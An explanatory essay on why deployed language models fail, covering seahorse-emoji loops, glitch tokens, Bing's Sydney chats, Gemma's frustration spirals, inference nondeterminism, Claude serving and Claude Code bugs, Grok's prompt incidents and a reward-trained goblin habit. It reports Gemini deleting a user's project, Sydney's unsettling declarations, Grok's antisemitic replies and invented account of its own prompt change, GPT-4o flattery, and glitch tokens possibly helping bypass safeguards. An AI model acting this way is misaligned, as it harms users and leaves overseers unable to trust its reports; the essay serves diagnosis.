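Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. In September 2025 users noticed that asking ChatGPT for one could produce a long string of failed attempts. ChatGPT would say it was providing the emoji, print a different one, correct itself and try again. One reply from GPT-5 went through a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish. The model can fulfil the same request for a horse or a fish, which differs by only one noun.

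Accounts of the discovery differ. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces the wider testing to a post by another user on 6 September, while *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who later analysed the failure in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* Some chatbots avoided the failure. In heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI simply answer that there is no such emoji. They also mention a blog post about the phenomenon, so they may have got the answer from writing about the failure.

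The loop starts when the model replies as if a seahorse emoji existed. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel, who suggests that the training data may contain text by many people who say they remember one. Alternatively, models may generalize from the other sea animals in Unicode, as people do. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

A false premise would normally produce one wrong answer. To see why it produces a loop here, consider how the network's last step scores a token:

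z(v) = w(v) · h

Here h is the final hidden state, w(v) is a list of numbers belonging to token v, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To print "hello", the network has to build a hidden state that points in much the same direction as the list for "hello". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation, in which a request for a seahorse emoji leads the network to build a hidden state that is roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". That is a reasonable way to build a hidden state for an emoji, but no token matches this one.

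A toy version has only three entries, for sea creature, horse and emoji. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and few have such clear meanings. The state for a seahorse emoji would be (1, 1, 1). A fish emoji with the list (1, 0, 1) scores 2, and so does a horse emoji with (0, 1, 1). A seahorse emoji would score 3, but the vocabulary has none, so the fish and horse emojis tie and the choice between them is random.

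The scoring formula always returns some token, and no step in the computation can signal that the right one is missing. The mismatch shows only once the wrong animal is part of the model's input. After "here is the seahorse emoji" and a picture of a horse, a correction is a likely continuation. But the user's request is still in the prompt, so the network builds much the same hidden state again, and again no token fits it.

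Vogel's evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that *interpreting GPT* introduced for an older OpenAI model. It applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state from an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would print if the network ended there. In a 2026 essay on Vogel's analysis, Spicker concludes that a model's knowledge of the world can differ from its knowledge of its own output vocabulary.

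The account fits the behaviour well, but the logit lens only reads hidden states and doesn't change them. It also displays only existing tokens, so it can't print "seahorse emoji", and an observer has to infer the combination from its parts. A more direct test would be to give a model a token for a seahorse emoji and see whether the loops stop. The account doesn't explain why some models escape the loop after one or two attempts and others don't.

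Loops also occur when every word the model needs is in its vocabulary. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google that get stuck on long factual lists. They asked the smallest model, E2B, for the 88 official constellations, and seven of eight replies ended in repetition. In one, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, ending with Virgo, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". If the list was alphabetical, as those names suggest, the model had skipped so many constellations that almost none were left after Virgo to fill the last 41 entries. As with the seahorse, it then had to give an answer that it didn't have.

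Rewording the prompt did not stop the loops, and neither did most changes to sampling. A strong penalty on tokens already used can stop them, but it causes other errors. With the penalty set high, one model invented commands in its code because it had already used the real ones, and its refusals came out as "I cannot help with thus".

Lazaridis and colleagues instead edited the networks. Reversing the output of a single neuron, a small unit in the network, stopped E2B's loops on the prompts used to find that neuron. Across four models, similar edits cut loops on new prompts and new random draws from 46 to 12 in 384 replies. The selected edits clearly outperformed random edits of the same size in some settings, but not for one of the models. The method for locating the important parts of a network also picked out different parts for different loops, so a successful edit doesn't establish where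 the loops come from. When the researchers allowed longer replies, the two larger models began "doom looping", spending thousands of tokens revising a fact they couldn't settle. Doom looping resembles the seahorse failure more closely, and its exact cause is still unknown.

### Tokens that training had hardly touched

Glitch tokens are tokens in a model's vocabulary that the model has learned almost nothing about. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, asked OpenAI's models to repeat strings. Most strings caused no trouble, but ChatGPT answered "distribute" when given "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" when given "TheNitromeFan". An older model, GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta, responded to glitch tokens with evasions ("I can't hear you"), odd spellings and insults ("You're a jerk", when asked to repeat "StreamerBot").

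Rumbelow and Watkins came across these strings by accident. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. While grouping embeddings into clusters, Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same strange strings near the clusters' centres. Many of the strings' embeddings were among the closest to the average embedding of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The pair looked up some of the strings online without success, then asked ChatGPT about them and got nonsense.

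They then asked the older model to repeat every token in the vocabulary and set aside the few thousand it got wrong. ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those when given them in lists of 50. About 241 of the 374 were fragments of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so were "truly weird".

In their explanation, OpenAI built the vocabulary from text scraped off the web, then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Many of the strange strings seem to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit usernames. A string common enough in the scraped text to get its own token may have been rare in the training text, so training would barely have adjusted its embedding.

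Rumbelow and Watkins called this "a possible, partial explanation", and later work has strengthened it. Another investigator searched a public reconstruction of the training text for GPT-2, an earlier model with the same vocabulary, and traced almost every token on the list to a source. So at least some of the tokens did appear in training, but the explanation requires only that they were rare.

Researchers have also used this explanation to find new glitch tokens. Training does little to distinguish under-trained tokens from one another, so their numerical representations stay unusually similar. A program can use the model's weights and vocabulary to flag these tokens, then check each one by prompting the model to repeat it. This method has found under-trained tokens in many models from different developers. They waste space in the vocabulary and can break software that feeds outside text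 to a model, and an attacker may be able to use them to get around safeguards.

This account does not explain why one string produced an insult and another a number, and Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why the tokens gathered near the average. They also saw the older model give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. They guessed that unfamiliar tokens leave several continuations almost equally likely, so that tiny rounding errors determine which one the model picks, as happened with "know" and "have" in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT, though the older model still behaved strangely.

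### Bing's long conversations

That same month Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. A long chat, which fills the prompt with the model's own earlier output, was enough to change its behaviour without any special word. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times columnist describes a long chat in which the bot gave its name as Sydney, wrote of dark desires and declared its love for him.

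Kevin Scott, a Microsoft executive, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Sydney had been unsettling users for months before the launch. Scott also said that most conversations in testing were shorter and more focused than Roose's, which may better explain how the company missed the problem.

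Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the preview's first week, reported that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. The likely reasons it gave were that a very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering and that the model sometimes picks up the tone of the user's messages. Scott told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love.

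Microsoft published no experiment that tested either reason. Length and content are linked in real chats, because people who talk to a chatbot for two hours are often testing its limits. Roose admitted trying to push the bot out of its comfort zone, according to Fortune (2023). To separate the two effects, a tester would need long, dull conversations as well as short, provocative ones.

Microsoft's remedy was to limit chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. It said when announcing the limit that most users found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The company later raised the session limit to 30 turns. By September 2023, Search Engine Roundtable reported, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin was calling it mostly a defence against bots, since "nobody hits 30".

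### Repeated rejection and Gemma's spirals

In August 2025 the press reported that Gemini, Google's chatbot, was producing streams of self-criticism and in some cases then deleting a user's project. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) varied the length and tone of conversations with nine newer models from seven families. They gave the models tasks and rejected their answers turn after turn. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests from real users. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair.

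Gemma 27B often expressed frustration when its answers to an impossible puzzle were repeatedly rejected with neutral messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again". By the eighth turn, more than 70% of its conversations had reached a frustration score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem" scored 6, and replies that scored 10 broke down into capital letters and crying emoji. With ordinary requests, no model reached 5 before the third turn, so a test of single replies would have missed the behaviour.

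So the user doesn't have to be hostile, at least with Gemma. Soligo and colleagues also showed that the text already in the conversation matters, by giving models the start of a highly distressed reply to continue. None consistently recovered. This is similar to Microsoft's suggestion about tone, except that the model continues its own tone instead of the user's.

To find where the tendency came from, Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. They gave each model the neutral opening of replies that had later turned desperate and let it continue them. Gemma's continuations showed high frustration 2% of the time before post-training and 6% after it. None of the continuations from the post-trained versions of two other open models, Qwen and OLMo, did. Google's post-training therefore seems to amplify the tendency, but Soligo and colleagues had no access to its details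 and can't identify which part of it is responsible. They couldn't run this comparison on Gemini.

The researchers reduced this behaviour by training Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, one calm and one frustrated, so that it became more likely to produce the calm kind. This cut high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including kinds of question the training had not covered, without lowering scores in mathematics or reasoning. Training on calm examples alone did not work. The trained model was much better at avoiding a spiral than at getting out of one. When it had to continue a reply that was already desperate, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

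### How far each case is explained

A cause is well established if changing it changes the behaviour, or if researchers can use it to correctly predict failures that nobody has seen yet. By that standard, the causes are much better established in some of the six cases than in others.

| Case | Best evidence about the cause | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Rarity in training predicts new glitch tokens in other models | Why a given token produces a given reply |
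| Seahorse emoji | The logit lens, together with an account of how scoring works | Why some models stop and others loop |
| Gemma's spirals | Comparison of models before and after post-training | Which part of post-training is responsible |
| Gemma 4's list loops | Small edits that reduce the loops | Whether the edited parts cause them |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | A hypothesis about political training | The cause, and the size of the effect for most triggers |
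| Bing's long chats | Two suggestions from Microsoft | Whether length or provocation mattered more |

Whether a failure has been fixed is a poor guide to how well it is understood. Microsoft contained Bing's behaviour within days by preventing long chats, while the best explanation of the seahorse loops did not include a fix. Understanding depends more on access to the model. Anyone can download Gemma, and researchers could examine the embeddings of models that shared GPT-3's vocabulary, but outsiders never had access to Bing's model.

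DeepSeek-R1's failure is still among the least understood, even though the model's weights are public. DeepSeek has also released the base model it trained R1 from. Running CrowdStrike's 50 tasks on both models, with and without the word "Tibet", would show whether the bias arose in post-training. Being sure of an eight-point difference would take more than 250 replies per version.

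## Faults in the software and instructions around a model

Users reach a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, only through a company's software. That software assembles the prompt, sends it to one of many servers, runs the network on it alongside other people's requests, and picks each token from the probabilities the network produces. Engineers can change any of these steps without retraining the model. Several failures that users complained about came from such changes, while the weights stayed the same.

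### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

At temperature zero, a model with unchanged weights should always give the same reply to the same prompt, but it often doesn't, even on a single type of computer. The usual explanation for this is mostly wrong, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines. Under that explanation, replies vary because a graphics chip performs thousands of additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish. But multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time, and the operations a language model uses to write text don't depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

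The variation comes from other users' requests, which servers process in the same batch because this is faster than handling each request separately. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can compute whole sums. When it is small, some parts would sit idle, so the software splits each long sum between several parts and adds the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

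Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The 16-bit number formats that servers commonly use are about this imprecise, keeping the equivalent of only two or three decimal digits.

The server would return the same replies if it were given the same batch of requests. But users can't control who else is sending requests, so they see replies vary for no visible reason.

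Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". The 992 must have diverged later, because they include at least 72 of the 80 versions.

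The replies diverge where two tokens are nearly tied, as they do between different hardware set-ups. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, score possible next tokens for the same texts, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At each one, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which means odds of about 51 to 49 or closer. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing, which rules out most other causes. At a rate of 0.19%, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have an 85% chance of at least one change if positions were independent.

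In a further run, switching from one 16-bit number format to a coarser one made the rounding differences exactly eight times as large and raised the number of changed tokens from 45 to 320. With a 32-bit format, no tokens changed. Text length also matters, and a tester who used only 512-token texts could wrongly conclude that the server was repeatable. At that length, batching made no difference at any of the batch sizes compared. With 384-token texts, it changed the scores at more than half of all positions in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32.

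Hardware and batch size affect a benchmark score more when replies are long and there are few questions. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or a little under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Scores for models that don't reason at length before answering varied less on both sets.

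Rounding also affects replies at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities directly and found that hardware and batch size significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8 but had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. It concludes that this can change what sampling produces, though sampling would vary the text anyway.

The remedy is to keep the order of addition the same, so Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in which it depended on batch size. Attention was the hardest, because a long conversation involves very long sums that the chip has to split to finish in reasonable time. Ordinary software divides a sum evenly into however many pieces it needs at the time, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number of pieces at the next. The new version fixes the piece size at 256 entries, so the same sum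 always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

Making replies repeatable slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the improved version of the repeatable software. Computing in 32 bits is another option, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. They tried to avoid the extra computation at run time by training small models to leave fewer near-ties. On school mathematics problems, the share of replies that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. For most purposes, that improvement seems too small to justify the loss of accuracy, since more than a third of replies still differed.

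Rounding doesn't make a model worse on average, because it tips some near-ties towards the right answer and others away from it. When many users report at once that a model has declined, the cause is probably something else.

### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

Users of Claude began reporting poor replies in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published the following month, attributes the poor replies to three separate bugs whose effects overlapped. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own adjustments, so a fault can affect some users and not others.

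The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread load between servers, and the share of misrouted requests began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Some users were affected more than these averages suggest. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too, so a user could get several bad replies in a row. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The problem was much rarer on Amazon's cloud service, where it affected 0.18% of Claude requests at its peak, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic doesn't explain why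 servers set up for long prompts gave worse replies to short ones.

On 25 August a second fault appeared, in the configuration of the Google chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the larger models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug or the remaining one affected.

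That remaining bug had a longer history. Claude samples from the most likely tokens that together hold 99% or 99.9% of the probability, so the software must first rank the tokens by probability. The model is spread over many chips, which makes ranking slow. In December 2024 engineers noticed that on the Google chips, at temperature zero, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

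In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the top tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the best token.

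Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, "Lyon" 2% and everything else 1%. If the software drops "Paris", the user will get a wrong answer even though the weights produced the right one, and about two times in three that answer will be "Lyon".

Anthropic calls the behaviour "frustratingly inconsistent". The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before the fault, whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, and the batch size. Because batch size mattered, whether a user hit the bug could depend on how many other people were using the server. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and judged from users' reports that Opus 3 probably had it too. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as well, as a precaution.

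Before this, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of misrouted requests must also have made the decline harder to detect. If a model scored 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, sending 0.8% of its requests to the wrong servers would lower the score only to 79.4%, even if every one of those replies was wrong. Chance alone moves such a score by more than a point from one set of questions to another. With 16% of requests misrouted, the fall could have been large, but only in a test that ran on the affected servers at the right time.

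The early complaints seemed no different from the usual ones. They grew more frequent towards the end of August, and Anthropic opened an investigation. Even when reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Each bug had different symptoms on different systems, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. For the ranking bug, engineers eventually wrote a small program that triggered the fault. The program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which suggested that the fault lay in the code for the Google chips, so they sent it to the team responsible for the compiler. They also replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one, after finding that exact ranking no longer slowed the system much.

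### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code performed badly again in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, says that the servers and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, worked normally throughout. The problems came from three changes to the products built on top of them: Claude Code, an assistant called Claude Cowork and a toolkit for programmers related to Claude Code.

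| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the "medium" setting did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could change the setting, but most people kept the default.

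Anthropic made this change deliberately and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff". In the same post, the company says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate of the models' weights, but a programmer whose tool now did less reasoning on each problem might reasonably feel that the tool had been degraded all the same.

The second change was meant to save computation. To answer each new message, the model uses the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier reasoning. Servers keep a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, so that they don't have to process them again, but they delete the copy if the user stays away. If the user came back after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning at that point to reduce the processing.

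The software should have done this once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning. Claude could see the edits it had made but less and less of why it had made them. Users said it was forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. Altering the conversation on every turn also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

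The bug got past several code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short automated test would not normally include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other, a change to how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

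Because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, and Anthropic released the line with the new model. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

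That figure comes from one of several evaluations, so it could be due to chance, as with CrowdStrike's many phrases. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, though Anthropic gives no margin of error. Anthropic also says that the line did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been harmless in a different prompt.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no pattern. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Fortune reported that some users felt the company had "gaslit" them. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter, because Anthropic published no figures for how many sessions the caching bug affected or how much worse the work in those sessions was.

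### Grok in May and July 2025

A change in instructions can also make a model bring up unrelated subjects. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which have little evidence behind them, in reply to unrelated questions. One of these questions came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

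xAI's explanation appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review of prompt changes. xAI gives no time for the end of the incident, which 404 Media puts at "a few hours".

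The statement doesn't name the person, quote the new instruction or explain how the change escaped review. Grok's own replies don't reliably fill these gaps. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the claims. Grok later blamed a "rogue employee" and gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text of the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against believing that text, since chatbots make things up. A model can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, but a prompt doesn't normally record who edited it, so Grok presumably took the story of the rogue employee from posts about the incident or made it up.

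xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces more of it. According to xAI, an update to the software that feeds the bot added a set of abandoned instructions to its prompt at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours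 after the update.

The old instructions ran to eleven lines. Some were harmless, such as one to reply in the same language as the post. xAI says it tested the effect of individual lines and found three responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The third told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. A model that follows this instruction in a thread full of hate speech will produce more of it. Grok was instructed to match the tone of posts, whereas Microsoft had suggested that Bing's chatbot picked up its users' tone by itself.

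This explanation fits the replies in hostile threads better than it fits the others. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, so Grok had no extremist tone to copy in those cases unless it came from elsewhere in the thread. xAI also suggested that the instructions led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values. That could explain the unprompted references, but the company published no results from its tests.

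Another possible cause is a line that xAI added to Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 4 July, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) drew attention to this line, which is not one of those xAI blamed. The timing slightly favours xAI's explanation, because the worst replies came within hours of the software update but at least a day after the new line was added. But the time of the update is known only from xAI, and the new line and the ones xAI blamed may have caused the replies together.

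The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* describes how The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but under the 6 July prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on topics such as abortion. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

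If the API ran the same model each time, the instructions alone caused those shifts. The experiment can't show what happened on 8 July, because the reporters worked from published prompts and xAI's software had added the old lines separately. xAI's main promise after the May incident was to publish the prompt, but that doesn't help much when other code can add to it. An outsider could now insert the eleven lines and compare the results, but would still have to guess how the bot on X selected and presented the surrounding posts.

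Web searches are another way for outside text to enter the prompt. In mid-July xAI acknowledged two more faults, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and found jokes about "MechaHitler". Publicity about the first failure had helped to cause this one, so no test before 8 July could have included it. When someone asked what Grok 4 thought about a subject, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk and tried to match them. xAI again responded by editing the prompt.

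### Testing the product as well as the weights

A test of the weights alone would have found none of these faults, because the weights were working as before. In March 2026, a benchmark run through Anthropic's API would have given Opus 4.6 its usual scores while Claude Code was discarding the model's reasoning. xAI likewise said that the July incident affected no other service that used its models.

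Testing the whole product is better, but the results go out of date quickly. According to *Groks instructies*, xAI first tests a new model alone, then connects it to the bot on X and tests the combination, including the system prompt, against the kinds of people who use the network. If xAI followed that procedure before July, it tested the right thing. But an update then changed the prompt, so the results no longer applied to the bot people were using.

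After two periods of degraded quality, Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users, and in 2026 to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the Claude Code system prompt, and removes lines one by one to see what each does. Removing one line at a time can miss a fault that either of two lines would cause on its own, because the remaining line still causes it. Testing every combination of lines would catch such faults but would be slow, since even the eleven lines added to Grok's prompt have 2,048 combinations.

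Engineers could look for server faults more directly by sending the same prompt to a live server and a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the replies token by token. Rounding makes this comparison unreliable, because it occasionally causes healthy servers to disagree too. Engineers could instead compare the probabilities and ignore small differences, but that would miss a fault like the one in Claude's ranking software, which dropped the most probable token after the network had computed the probabilities correctly. With the repeatable arithmetic that Thinking Machines built, any difference between servers with the same hardware and software would be a sign of trouble. Detecting faults this way is a stronger reason to use that arithmetic than getting the same reply to a prompt twice.

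A rate of bad behaviour measured before release applies only to the combination of weights, instructions and software tested. Even a test that imitates the product can mislead where the imitation is imperfect. Instructions can also hide faults in a model's weights. OpenAI told Codex, its programming agent, not to mention goblins, so anyone who tested only Codex with that instruction in place could have underestimated how strongly the model tended to mention them.

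## Habits learned in training that became visible after release

The instruction in Codex against mentioning goblins hid a habit that OpenAI had unintentionally trained into its models. A year earlier, GPT-4o had picked up a habit of flattery in training, and in November 2026 testers reported that some new models swear while they work. Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, a reward applied in one setting can change its behaviour in others. Tests before release rarely catch such changes, because nobody measures a particular habit until someone has noticed it.

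### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI first saw clearly that ChatGPT had a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, though the habit may be older. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

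"Goblin" is a rare word, so it could still be uncommon after a 175% rise. OpenAI doesn't say how often it appeared, but if the rate had been one reply in 10,000, it would have risen to 2.75 in 10,000, and most users would still never see the word. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

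The prompt must explain part of this, since a model told to be playful will probably produce more whimsical metaphors than one told to be efficient, regardless of training. But mentions of goblins were also increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions.

OpenAI used Codex to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it gave higher scores to the responses with those words.

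A signal unaffected by the words would do this in about half the datasets. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with responses containing the creature words scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Even a small difference in scores could have produced the habit, because training repeats the comparison over many responses and pushes the model the same way each time.

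A high score for a single goblin metaphor is defensible, since the metaphor is playful and training was meant to encourage playfulness. But a reward that scores each response separately can't detect that the model made the same joke in the previous hundred responses.

### Why they appeared without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had never applied this reward. (The "fuzzy chaos gremlin" on the company's help page belongs to the Friendly personality.) To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

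The formula for token probabilities suggests why the proportions might match. A token's score is w(v) · h, and the list w(v) is the same under every prompt. Suppose training raises the score of "goblin" by an amount c, whether or not the Nerdy prompt is present. Because the word is rare, the sum over all the other tokens hardly changes, so at T = 1

p_after ≈ p_before × e^c

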